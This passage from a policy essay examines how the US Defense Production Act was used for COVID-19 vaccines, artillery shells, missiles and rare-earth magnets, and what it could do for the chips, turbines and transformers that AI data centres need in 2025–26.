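None of these steps needed the DPA. The science came from years of earlier research, companies could overlap their trials if the FDA agreed, and the FDA authorised the vaccines under a separate emergency law. The government could use its ordinary contracting powers to promise to buy doses, with money from Congress's pandemic laws.

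### What priority ratings added

The act itself helped vaccine makers get supplies. Factories needed filters, chemicals and disposable bioreactor bags, the sterile liners for the tanks in which many vaccines are made. Vaccine makers around the world wanted the same things at once. One American plant told GAO that it was waiting four to 12 weeks for items that used to ship within a week.

Operation Warp Speed began using priority ratings in August 2020, according to the DVIDS military news article *Defense Production Act is shot in the arm for Warp Speed’s mission*. By December it had placed ratings on 18 supply contracts, and by spring 2021 all six vaccines had them. Most of the companies told GAO that the ratings helped keep supplies coming.

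From late February to late March 2021, manufacturers released an average of 24 million vaccine doses a week. If a missing filter had stopped all production for a week, about that many doses would have arrived a week late, while thousands of Americans were still dying of COVID-19 each week. Preventing even part of such a delay more than justified the paperwork that a rating required.

The priority ratings did more to keep factories running than to bring the first vaccine sooner. Pfizer seems to have gained priority for its supplies only in late December 2020, after the FDA authorised its vaccine. In February 2021, the Biden administration extended that priority to filling pumps and filtration equipment. Prashant Yadav, a medical supply chain expert, told Fortune (2021) that this could take months to have an effect, because factories still had to obtain and install the equipment under strict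 rules.

Another expert, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, thought drug companies would have to make one another's vaccines to increase the country's capacity meaningfully. The administration soon tried this. Baker recounts that it used priority ratings to help Merck get the supplies to make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. But neither of the Merck plants involved was operating in March 2021, and neither would contribute to Johnson & Johnson's first 100 million doses for the government.

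Priority ratings, which move an order ahead of others, could not fix other bottlenecks. Two vaccine plants were so short of trained staff that Operation Warp Speed asked the Pentagon to lend them 16 quality-control workers. The State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians who could install specialised machines. A fire at one American plant delayed a raw material by four to ten weeks, and an explosion abroad disrupted another source of the same material.

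### Who waited longer

Giving vaccine makers priority meant that other buyers waited longer for supplies. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine division, Janssen, told GAO that ratings for several COVID-19 vaccines could cause shortages of other life-saving medicines. It also warned that the ratings could encourage companies to hoard materials they were afraid of losing to a rated order. Such hoarding could have made the original shortage worse. Government officials reported in spring 2021 that the ratings were beginning to crowd out makers of other medicines and of the seasonal flu vaccine.

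HHS replied that the main cause was worldwide demand, as manufacturers tried to make vaccine for more than seven billion people in existing factories. That explains the shortage well, but the complaint was about who had to bear it. GAO did not report how many patients missed a treatment, so we know that the ratings displaced other producers but not how much harm this did. For a few months in 2021, most Americans would probably have accepted a delay to some other medicines in return for faster vaccination, but they had less reason to accept it for a vaccine that the country was not using.

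Three of the six vaccines, those from AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, had rated contracts but no FDA authorisation by the end of March 2021. AstraZeneca was nevertheless running its American production at full capacity. During the trials, it made sense to give every candidate priority because any of them might have been the only one that worked. By spring, Pfizer and Moderna were on course to deliver 400 million doses by the end of May, so the case for reserving materials for the others was much weaker. The government removed the ratings from those three vaccines in June.

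Foreign manufacturers complained too. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, publicly asked President Biden to lift what he called an embargo on raw materials. There was no formal embargo, but American suppliers had to fill rated orders before unrated orders from India. Later that month, during a severe wave of infections in India, the United States redirected its own order of AstraZeneca supplies there, enough to make more than 20 million doses.

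The trade economist Chad Bown (2022) points out that the rated contracts helped the United States make hundreds of millions of doses by early 2021, but factories in the European Union and India soon overtook it. In his working paper, he also considers whether price limits in the rated contracts worsened the shortage of materials. A supplier that can't charge more for a scarce filter has less reason to build another filter line. But removing the ratings would not have created more filters. Bown told FreightWaves that there would still have been "massive demand" for very few pieces of equipment.

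A government could reduce this conflict by paying suppliers to expand before a rush for materials begins. Bown (2023) argues that supply chains spread across several countries made the shortages worse, so one government's subsidy for a vaccine factory could leave another country's factory without parts. Subsidising the makers of bags and filters may then help everyone more than subsidising another vaccine plant.

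### Pandemic money for defence companies

In March 2020 Congress gave the Pentagon $1 billion for DPA purchases to prevent, prepare for and respond to COVID-19. The Pentagon planned to spend about $213 million of it on medical supplies and $687 million on defence companies, mostly in aviation, space, shipbuilding and microelectronics. It set aside the other $100 million to support loans.

The Pentagon argued that the pandemic had caused financial distress among its suppliers. This was a reasonable concern, since an aircraft parts maker might lose its airline customers in a few weeks, and if it went bankrupt the Air Force could spend years finding a replacement. But Congress had appropriated the money to respond to COVID-19, and it is a stretch to describe the spending that way when defence companies received more than three times as much as producers of medical supplies.

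The spending probably did not cause the shortage of masks that summer, because officials lacked finished contracts more than funds. HHS had another $1.3 billion for expanding medical production, and by the end of September 2020 the Pentagon had awarded only about two-fifths of the combined medical money. The spending did more harm to Congress's ability to know what it was paying for. GAO found that only four of the 25 rated medical contracts it had identified by then appeared as rated in the government's procurement database. Agencies have since improved their records, but GAO reported in a later review that the agency running the DPA loan programme had still not evaluated whether the programme worked.

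### What had to exist already

The act worked fastest when a company was already making the product and the government needed it more urgently than other customers. A rating could then get a filter to a vaccine plant within weeks. Expanding N95 production took about a year, because manufacturers already knew how to make the masks but had to install new lines. For nitrile gloves, the country had to build most of an industry, which officials expected to take more than three years. Ventilators were an exception, but only because experienced manufacturers supplied the designs and the car makers had idle factories.

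A guaranteed buyer mattered in nearly all these cases, and it is hard to tell how much a priority rating would have achieved without one. General Motors had little reason to make 30,000 ventilators without a promise of payment. The pandemic therefore supports premise 4 much more clearly for priority ratings combined with large purchases than for ratings alone.

Nobody had a COVID-19 vaccine at the start of 2020, but researchers already had several promising ways to make one, and everyone agreed on what would count as success. The government could simply sign a contract to pay Pfizer for doses once the FDA had authorised them. An "Operation Warp Speed for AI" would need a similarly clear goal. Such a contract would be fairly easy to write for a power plant or a delivery of chips, but much harder for AGI, which has no agreed definition.

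## Munitions and critical minerals since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American factories were making about 14,000 artillery shells of 155 mm calibre a month. The United States has since given Ukraine more than three million, which would have taken almost 18 years to replace at that rate. It needed new shell factories and new sources of certain minerals for which it depended on China, but it was not fighting a general war. Title III of the Defense Production Act is meant to pay for capacity under those conditions, so these two cases test it better than the Second World War does.

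### One shell, four plants

In December 2022 the Army planned to make 20,000 shells a month by the following spring and 40,000 by 2025. Within weeks it raised its target to 90,000 in two years, and it later settled on 100,000 by October 2025. Output doubled at first, to about 28,000 by the autumn of 2023, but then grew more slowly. In March 2026, five months after the deadline, the Army was making 36,000 a month, according to Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

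One plant forges and machines a shell's steel body, and another fills it with explosive and packs it. Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's inspector general concluded the metal bodies were "the limiting factor" in reaching 100,000 shells. Four plants were supposed to supply the bodies. The figures are from Breaking Defense.

| Plant | Planned bodies per month | Bodies per month, March 2026 |
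|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Ontario | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

The plants were making about 10,000 more shell bodies a month than the Army was turning into finished shells, so metal parts probably weren't the only problem. The inspector general found that the Army had also missed its goal for filling and packing shells.

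The Mesquite plant was the most expensive failure. The Army gave General Dynamics the contract in November 2022 and spent $469 million on the plant, which opened in May 2024. The company proposed adapting existing equipment designed for an older shell, the M107, to make the slightly longer and heavier M795. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) quotes the inspector general's findings that Army officials knew the process was unproven but expected it to be faster than ordering new machines. By March 2026 the plant had not made any shell bodies that met the specification.

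It was reasonable for the Army to take a risk on an untested process in late 2022, when Ukraine was firing thousands of shells a day. But the Army was relying on that one process for 30 per cent of its planned shell output, and more than three years later it still had no plan for replacing those shells if the process failed. The Manhattan Project had funded several routes to the bomb in case any one of them failed.

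General Dynamics has since agreed to replace the equipment and finish the plant partly with its own money, reportedly $200 million. The Army now expects 20,000 bodies a month from Mesquite and, by December 2028, another 9,000 from new suppliers. If the three older plants also reach their targets, the monthly total will be 100,000, more than three years late.

Filling capacity should grow sooner. The Army expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, after modernising its Iowa plant and adding new ones in Kansas and Arkansas. Unless it finds more shell bodies, about 40,000 a month of that capacity will go unused.

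The supply of explosives also constrains munitions production. The United States stopped making its own TNT in the 1980s and has relied on imports, mainly from Poland in recent years. In November 2024 the Army signed a $435 million contract for a TNT plant in Kentucky, which it expected to open in 2028.

### What the DPA paid for

Very little of the money for shells came through the DPA. Congress paid for the Mesquite artillery complex through supplemental spending laws for fiscal 2022 and 2023. In August 2025 the Army signed a $635 million contract for another complex in Iowa. *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility* (Chambers, 2025) cites general procurement law as the contract's legal basis. That law let the Army choose a contractor without competition and start work before agreeing on the final price, which reduces the government's need for the DPA.

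Title III money went mostly to less visible suppliers. Congress provided $600 million for Defense Production Act work in a 2022 Ukraine spending law, and that October President Biden waived some of the usual conditions on using Title III. In April 2023 the Pentagon used the act to give Aerojet Rocketdyne $215.6 million to expand its production of solid rocket motors for missiles. By September 2024 the Pentagon put its total investment in domestic munitions capacity at $5.3 billion.

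The larger totals for Defense Production Act (DPA) funding can be misleading. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal 2020, of which $11 billion came from two pandemic laws. The rest includes $600 million for Ukraine, $500 million from the Inflation Reduction Act and $1 billion from the 2025 budget law.

The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027, about $30.4 billion, is more than twice that seven-year total. It includes $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. From fiscal 2010 to 2019, Congress put about $952 million into the DPA Fund, according to the Hudson Institute. An office that had trouble committing $2 billion in 2025 would struggle to spend fifteen times that amount well, especially since some recent DPA money has gone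 to energy projects such as a gas pipeline, according to Roll Call.

In November 2026, federal auditors found that the Pentagon had no "overarching plan" linking munitions production and funding to what the armed forces need, according to *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026).

### Why some missiles did better than others

Missiles are harder to make than shells, and their production grew very unevenly after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Loidolt, 2025) compares four missiles that the United States sent to Ukraine. The Pentagon quickly found money and signed contracts for all four, but the amount the military had been buying before the invasion differed from missile to missile.

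| Missile | Purchases before the invasion | Change in production, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger (anti-aircraft, shoulder-fired) | No American purchases for 18 years | Deliveries from the May 2022 order not expected before mid-2026 |
| Javelin (anti-tank, shoulder-fired) | Production line barely active | Up 14% |
| GMLRS (guided artillery rocket) | Over 26,000 by the US and partners, 2017–2021 | Up 40% |
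| PAC-3 MSE (Patriot interceptor) | Over 1,000 by the Army, 2015–2021 | Up more than 100% |

Production can be hard to restart after orders stop, as happened with the Stinger missile. Some parts of its guidance system were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign them. Workers assemble the missile by hand, and most of those who knew how had retired. The line had started and stopped seven times with foreign orders, so the manufacturer had little reason to keep people or equipment ready.

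The Patriot interceptor had steady orders, and its maker began expanding the factory in 2019 and finished in late 2022, just as demand rose. Loidolt concludes that purchases and investment before the crisis, rather than the emergency money, explain the differences.

Four missiles are a small sample, and they did not receive equal emergency funding. The Pentagon spent $755 million of that funding on the Patriot interceptor, including replacement missiles, and $78 million on expanding Javelin production. These figures cover different things, but the gap is large enough that funding after 2022 may have contributed more than Loidolt allows. The timing of the Patriot factory is still strong evidence for the main point, because construction began in 2019, before any contract signed after the invasion.

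A limited supply of rocket motors held back production of several of these missiles at once. By one estimate, the supply chains for solid rocket motors include 1,000 lower-level suppliers. Motor makers also have few civilian customers to provide work between wars. Paying for another missile assembly line does not help much if every line is short of the same motor. The Pentagon has known about such problems for decades. After a mobilisation exercise in 1982, it concluded that a six-month surge would produce only a "negligible increase" in output.

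### The June 2026 finding

The war with Iran used up interceptors and other missiles, making the shortage more urgent. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* compares the Pentagon's requests before and after the war. The Pentagon asked for 37 THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at high altitude, in fiscal 2026 and 857 in fiscal 2027. Its requests for Tomahawk cruise missiles rose from 57 to 1,049. Advanced missiles like these take 25 to 51 months to manufacture.

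On 11 June 2026 President Trump formally found that conditions in the munitions industry "may pose a direct threat to the national defense". The determination (Federal Register, 2026) cites limited capacity, fragile supply chains and parts that take a long time to obtain. It gives the defense secretary, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, the power to arrange voluntary agreements under Title VII. It provides no money and does not order any company to produce anything.

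Companies might need a voluntary agreement because of antitrust law. Suppose three missile makers buy motors from the same supplier, and each knows only its own orders. If they met privately to decide whose motors should come first, a court could treat the meeting as a conspiracy. Under a voluntary agreement, they could compare schedules with officials, discover that all three were about to run short of the same igniter, and agree on a common design that a second supplier could make. Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) lists motors, igniters and guidance systems among the most constrained parts.

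The companies could also use such meetings to keep out new competitors or keep prices high, so the law sets conditions. The defence secretary must consult antitrust officials and get approval before using the power. The Department of Energy's *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains that the antitrust protection is a defence a company can raise in court if it has met the criteria. Before the Energy Department's own agreement could take effect, the Justice Department's antitrust chief had to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve its purpose.

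As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a munitions agreement under the June finding. It has signed several production deals with individual companies, but these are not agreements under that finding. In August it reached framework agreements with Boeing and RTX to make more SM-3 interceptors (Edwards, 2026, *DOW, Boeing & RTX Sign SM-3 Missile Production Agreements*). It then signed seven-year agreements with Lockheed Martin and General Dynamics covering PAC-3 and THAAD (Edwards, 2026, *DOW Inks 7-Year Deals With GD, Lockheed on PAC-3, THAAD*).

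These deals may matter more than the finding, because a company that expects seven years of orders has a reason to train workers and buy machines. The makers of Stinger had no such reason. The Pentagon also gave companies 21 days to propose ways to speed up production but has not disclosed their answers, Oliverio (2026) reported in September in *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons*, so outsiders can't yet judge how much extra output to expect.

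### The price floor for MP Materials

Rare earths are a group of metals, two of which, neodymium and praseodymium, go into the strongest permanent magnets. Missiles, fighter jets and electric cars use these magnets. China makes about 90 per cent of the world's rare-earth magnets, and in April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets containing them. Some car makers abroad had to stop production lines within weeks.

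The United States has one large working rare-earth mine, at Mountain Pass in California. In July 2025 the Pentagon made a deal with its owner, MP Materials, relying on Title III for the central investment. The deal had three main parts:

- **Equity stake:** the Pentagon bought $400 million of preferred stock and received warrants to buy more, enough for about 15 per cent of the company in all.
- **Price floor:** for ten years, the government guarantees MP at least $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium, almost twice the Chinese market price at the time.
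- **Purchase commitment:** the government guarantees buyers for all the magnets from a new factory for ten years after it is built, and a minimum annual profit of $140 million before interest, tax and depreciation.

MP also got a $150 million loan to separate heavier rare earths, from a different Pentagon lending office.

To see why the price floor matters, suppose a new American producer needs $90 a kilogram to cover its costs and repay its loans, while Chinese producers can make money at $50. The American plant would be profitable at a market price of $100, but Chinese companies could cut the price to $60 once it opens. The plant would then lose $30 on every kilogram and might close, after which they could raise the price again. A bank that expects this won't lend, so the plant won't be built even if Chinese companies never cut their prices.

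Something similar happened at the Mountain Pass mine. Rare-earth prices soared after China restricted exports in 2010, and the mine's previous owner, Molycorp, spent more than $1 billion rebuilding it. Prices then collapsed, and Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. A lender would lose its money whether or not China planned the collapse. It could have happened without a plan, since high prices also encouraged illegal mining and led customers to use less.

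If the market price is $60 a kilogram, the government pays MP the $50 difference between that and the $110 floor. On 5,000 tonnes a year, that would cost $250 million. Chinese producers would have less reason to start a price war, because lower prices would reduce their earnings on much larger sales without driving MP out of business. If the price rises above $110, the government will receive 30 per cent of the excess once the new factory is running.

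The payment depends on the market price, not on MP's costs, so the company still gains by mining more cheaply. The guaranteed profit on magnets weakens that incentive. The deal also leaves other American producers exposed to the same price cuts, and they now compete with a company whose largest shareholder is the Pentagon.

Five days after MP announced the deal, Apple agreed to buy $500 million of its magnets, though the two companies must have been talking before then. The price floor took effect in the last quarter of 2025. In January 2026 MP chose a site for the factory in Northlake, Texas, and it plans to begin commissioning the plant in 2028. The plant would add 7,000 tonnes of magnets a year and bring MP's total capacity to 10,000. The schedule is plausible, because MP's first magnet factory, in Fort Worth, broke ground in April 2022 and began trial production in January 2025.

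### Three or four years

New capacity took years to build in every one of these cases, even when the money came quickly.

| Project | Start | First output or completion |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptor factory expansion | 2019 | Late 2022 |
| Stinger restart | May 2022 | Mid-2026 at the earliest |
| Mesquite shell bodies | November 2022 | None by March 2026 |
| Kentucky TNT plant | November 2024 | 2028 (planned) |
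| MP's second magnet factory | July 2025 | 2028 (planned) |

If a lead of a few months in 2027 will decide the AI race, a factory the government pays for now will almost certainly open too late. Title III could then help only where a company already had a building, trained workers and a working design, as the makers of the Patriot interceptor did. Premise 4 would fail for most new plants, however much Congress spent.

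If the rivalry lasts ten years, a plant that takes four years to build can still produce for six. The government would have to choose what to build before it knew what it would need, and keep buying even when the danger seemed to have passed. It did neither for the Stinger missile, and by 2022 the manufacturer could no longer buy all the parts.

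## Electricity, chips and data centres, 2025 to 2026

A company that wants to train a leading AI model needs tens of thousands of processors, fast memory, and as much electricity as a small city uses. In 2026 American companies had to wait for all of these. That supports premise 2, that a shortage of physical inputs limits the leader. Premise 3, that the law covers those inputs, is harder to defend because many of the factories are abroad.

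### Chips and memory

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most AI processors but does not make them. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones in Taiwan, where it also does most of the packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. TSMC's first Arizona plant began volume production in late 2024, more than four years after the company announced it. In October 2025 Nvidia presented the first American-made wafer of its Blackwell processors, but such wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

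The US government can place a rated order that binds Nvidia or TSMC's plant in Arizona. But Nvidia cannot pass the rating on to suppliers in Taiwan, as an American transformer maker can to an American steel mill. The order would therefore move finished processors from one Nvidia customer to another without increasing production. Nvidia's largest customers include most of the American companies that the government wants to win the AI race, so officials would have to choose which of them should wait.

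High-bandwidth memory is at least as hard to reach. It consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor, which would be idle much of the time if data arrived more slowly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. SK Hynix announced in October 2025 that it had sold its whole output for 2026. Micron, the third big producer, is American and had sold all its high-bandwidth memory for 2026 by December 2025. But Micron has made this memory mainly in Taiwan and Japan, and did not expect the first wafers from its new Idaho plant until mid-2027.

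The Pentagon signed an arrangement with South Korea in 2023 that lets each government ask the other's companies to prioritise its defence orders. The companies can refuse, and an order for a commercial data centre would not fit the arrangement well.

Title III could help pay for more chip plants in the United States, but Congress has already paid for some through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. That act provided $39 billion for chip manufacturing, and TSMC's Arizona plants alone won up to $6.6 billion of it. By comparison, Congress put at least $4.4 billion into the DPA Fund for Title III between fiscal 2020 and 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

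### Gas turbines

Many data-centre developers now plan to generate their own electricity from gas because the grid cannot connect them soon enough. They then have to wait for a new turbine, and *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) puts that wait at four to seven years, depending on the model.

GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi of Japan dominate the market for large turbines. Jaffe (2026) reported in August that GE Vernova's backlog had reached 116 gigawatts, with new deliveries scheduled for 2031. In one quarter the company had shipped three gigawatts and signed orders and reservations for 20. At that rate of shipment, it would need almost ten years to clear the backlog. According to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*, the company plans to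 make 24 gigawatts a year by 2028, which would cut that time to about five years.

Part of GE Vernova's new capacity is in South Carolina and the rest is in France. The DPA applies to suppliers like the American factory, and a rated order there could get one project its turbine years earlier. Another project would have to wait longer, because the factory is already making turbines as fast as it can.

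### Transformers

Estimates of the wait for a large transformer vary considerably. A mid-2025 survey cited by POWER Magazine found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid. pv magazine (2026) reported in May that the wait for high-capacity units had reached up to four years. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives shorter waits, with most units taking over 12 months and only the largest taking over 24. It also reports that new factories are opening, especially in the United States. Some of the difference probably comes from which sizes each source counts.

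Yao and Dvorkin (2026), in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, estimated how large the American shortage of transformers, converters and similar equipment will become. They added the equipment that new power plants and customers will need by 2030 to what utilities will need to replace old units. They converted the total into tons of copper, steel and other metals, and compared it with what American equipment makers can expect to obtain. They project that, if demand for electricity grows fast, the country will be about 28.5 per cent short of this equipment by 2030. Copper runs short first, from 2027.

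Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, puts the shortfall in transformers alone at nearly 15 per cent in that scenario. Data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the missing equipment. If demand grew only modestly, there would be enough transformers but not enough of the other equipment.

The model uses metal supply as a proxy for factory capacity because manufacturers keep their capacity secret. The forecast could be too pessimistic, since a transformer maker with rich customers can outbid a plumbing supplier for copper. It could also be too optimistic, because the model leaves out shortages of factory space and skilled winders. If metal is the bottleneck, new transformer factories won't end the shortage, and spending on copper or steel would help more.

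Electrical steel, which forms a transformer's core, is an obvious candidate for that money. Tuddenham notes that only one American mill makes the kind that large transformers need. The government could place a rated order with that mill, but the order would not enable it to make more steel.

The act also cannot reach most transformer makers. DistroForge, a trade blog, puts imports at 80 per cent of the American supply of power transformers. The exact figure may be unreliable, but nobody disputes that the country imports a great many. In autumn 2026 President Trump made some of them harder to buy with a ban aimed at Chinese grid equipment. Its effect depends on how the Energy Department applies it, according to POWER Magazine's *Executive Order 14421* (2026). In *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026), industry groups supported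 the aim of a secure grid but said that restrictions based on geography threatened investment. There may be good security reasons for the ban, but it will lengthen the wait for transformers if American and allied factories can't replace what it keeps out.

### Connections, permits and people

In some regions a new data centre has to wait more than five years for a grid connection, Newkirk and colleagues report. The utility has to study whether its lines can carry the load, decide who pays for new ones, and obtain permits to build them. In principle Title I covers services as well as goods, so the government might try to give one data centre's connection priority. That would move the data centre ahead of other projects that need the same substation, but the lines would take just as long to build.

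Developers can power data centres without the grid, at extra cost. Newkirk and colleagues compared four ways to power an AI data centre at sites across the country: a grid connection, on-site gas turbines, and two designs that combine solar panels with batteries. One solar design uses direct current throughout, which avoids some conversion losses because panels produce direct current and batteries and chips use it.

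The study adds the cost of electricity to the value of the computing the owner loses while waiting for power. On electricity cost alone, the direct-current design is rarely the cheapest. With lost computing included, it is cheapest in 85 per cent of locations, because earlier work suggests that developers can get permits for a solar site and build it in about two years. If gas plants become available sooner than expected, the figure falls to 55 per cent. A shortage of turbines therefore need not hold back a developer with enough land and money, although China supplies many of the world's panels and batteries.

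The president's power to put government contracts first expressly excludes only one input, skilled workers, because it applies to contracts "other than contracts of employment". Officials who make a company accept an order for a transformer still cannot make an electrician take a job installing it. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona plant by about a year because it could not find enough specialists to install the equipment. Public money can pay for training, but an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, about as long as the wait for a turbine.

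### What the April 2026 determinations allow

On 20 April 2026 President Trump signed five determinations under Title III of the Defense Production Act, covering coal, oil, natural gas, grid equipment and large energy projects. They rely on the national energy emergency he declared in January 2025.

*Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (Federal Register, 2026) lists transformers, transmission lines, circuit breakers, electrical core steel and the tools for making them as essential to national defence, and finds that industry will not provide enough of them in time without help. *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (Federal Register, 2026) makes similar findings for "large-scale energy and energy-related infrastructure", a category broad enough to include almost any big power project. It also covers engineering, buying sites and obtaining permits.

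Both documents authorise the energy secretary to buy goods, commit to future purchases and finance new capacity, and both waive most of the act's usual conditions. Neither mentions data centres or artificial intelligence. A data centre could still benefit if, for example, the government paid for a factory that supplied its transformers, but neither document gives data centres priority over hospitals or army bases.

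The determinations also came without funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* welcomes the attention to grid equipment but questions how one department could support coal, oil, gas, the grid and large projects at once with no clear budget. President Biden had made a similar finding for transformers in June 2022 (White House's *Memorandum on Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303* (2022)), and four years later the wait for a large transformer was still over two years.

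### Where the money went

The money that eventually arrived came mainly from the $1 billion that Republicans in Congress had put into the 2025 budget law for DPA purchases. FAS warned that the Pentagon's deal with MP Materials might already have used some of it. The table shows the maximum amounts the Energy Department had announced by late October 2026. The refinery figure comes from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) and the others from Roll Call.

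| Project | Up to ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | 425 |
| Oil refineries | 150 |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | 75 |
| Transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia | 50 |
| Constitution gas pipeline, Pennsylvania to New York | 42 |
| Total | 742 |

Two-thirds of the total is for coal. The coal plants may well help to power data centres, and upgrading an existing plant is faster than waiting for a turbine. The export terminal will not add to the electricity supply in the United States. None of the five awards pays for a factory that makes transformers, turbines or electrical steel. Congress separately gave the Energy Department $375 million in fiscal 2026 to strengthen the supply of transformers and their parts, but that was an ordinary appropriation, which the department cannot normally spend through the DPA.

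Less than two weeks before the midterm elections, Roll Call described the fund as "a piggy bank of sorts" for projects that the administration and Republican lawmakers favour. Mike Lawler, a Republican in a closely fought New York seat, joined two cabinet members to announce the pipeline money. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican whom forecasters considered potentially vulnerable, was there for the transmission award. Vice President JD Vance announced support for a refinery in Tyler, Texas, while campaigning in the state for the Republican Senate candidate.

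The administration cites energy security and lower prices as its reasons for the awards. One of the April determinations calls natural gas "critical to sustaining United States defense operations". Energy Secretary Chris Wright defended the coal awards in June as a way to reinforce supply chains and advance "American energy dominance". The department promises that the refineries will bring millions more gallons of fuel a day and lower prices, though the experts consulted in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* were sceptical.

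The timing looks political, but a project in a marginal district can still be useful. A better test is whether the money removes an obstacle that private investors could not, and the transmission project does fairly well on it. The project should add about 290 megawatts of capacity within two years, enough for roughly 220,000 processors of the kind Newkirk and colleagues modelled, though the power company's other customers will share it. *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that the department turned to DPA money as an infrastructure grant from the Biden years was running out.

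The case for funding the pipeline is weaker. Its owner, Williams, is one of the largest pipeline companies in the country and had record results in early 2026. Oil & Gas Watch's *Proposed 125-mile Constitution Pipeline to receive $42 million in taxpayer funding* (2026) points out that the department did not explain why the company needed public money. The award will pay for permitting and other work before construction. The main obstacle has been New York State, which refused the pipeline a water permit in 2016 and still opposed it in January 2026. Lack of money does not seem to be the reason for the delay, though a better-funded application might succeed.

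### What public money adds

Private companies are spending far more. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to about $740 billion, or $2 billion a day, so the $1 billion appropriation equals about half a day of their spending.

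These companies are also willing to pay a great deal to start sooner. A data centre that could rent out 100,000 processors for $2 an hour each would lose about $146 million in revenue from a month's delay. It would use roughly 100 megawatts on average, including cooling, so at eight cents a kilowatt-hour its electricity would cost about $6 million a month. The owner could pay twice that price for two years and lose no more than it would from the delay. Siemens Energy told S&P Global that turbine customers were still willing to pay extra for faster delivery.

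A subsidy to such a company would mostly pay for something it was going to do anyway. Support for premise 4, that using the law adds output or speed, must come from cases where high prices have not already had that effect.

One possible case is a manufacturer that fears the boom will end. In the early 2000s American power companies ordered far more gas turbines than they turned out to need, and manufacturers had to cut back when orders collapsed. A company that remembers this may refuse to build a factory for a few good years of demand, but a purchase commitment could persuade it to build.

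A second electrical steel mill would help every transformer maker and every data centre, so each company has a reason to hope that another will pay for it. But a few very large buyers could easily share the cost, and they have plenty of incentive to do so. According to *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (Marshall, 2026), the American market for data centres' electrical equipment could grow from $20 billion to $65 billion by 2030. Before spending public money, officials should find out whether anyone is already planning the mill, which they can do with the survey power in Title VII.

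Even then, a new mill or turbine factory would probably take as long to open as most of the munitions and magnet plants, so it could help only in a long rivalry.

### Who would wait longer

Priority ratings can take effect much faster than new factories can be built, and the Energy Department has had the power to use Title I for energy needs since March 2026. But large AI companies are already near the front of most queues. Yury Dvorkin, who co-wrote the transformer study, told Fortune, "Transformers will first be delivered to whoever can pay the highest premium." He doubted that a small utility could compete with a big data-centre company.

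If the government gave an AI project priority for a transformer, another AI company might lose out, in which case the country as a whole would gain little. A utility trying to replace a worn-out unit before it fails might also lose out. Households would then pay more for a less reliable supply, as Dvorkin explained to Trapnell (2026) in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*.

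The delay could even affect AI companies, because power stations need transformers too. Suppose a data centre with a rated order gets a factory's next large transformer ahead of a new 500-megawatt power station. The data centre can connect to the grid, but the electricity that it and its neighbours were counting on arrives months late.

A supplier may not charge extra for a rated order, so an AI company with a priority rating could avoid the premium it would otherwise have offered for faster delivery. The supplier would then have less money and less reason to expand.

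The government could instead put American customers ahead of foreign ones, which high prices alone do not do. FAS mentions this as a possible use of Title I. American projects would then get their turbines sooner, ahead of buyers such as GE Vernova's recent customers in Brazil and Qatar. But the United States depends on other countries for transformers, memory and processors, and those countries could retaliate by favouring their own customers, as 3M warned other countries would when Washington restricted mask exports in 2020.

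A rating makes more sense for a buyer that has an urgent need but cannot outbid the AI companies, such as a military base or a small utility after a storm. The law would then protect other users from the data-centre boom. Federal officials have already treated data centres as the customers best able to wait. In October 2026 an emergency order allowed a power distributor to move large customers onto back-up supplies if needed to prevent blackouts (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).

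### A public computing cloud

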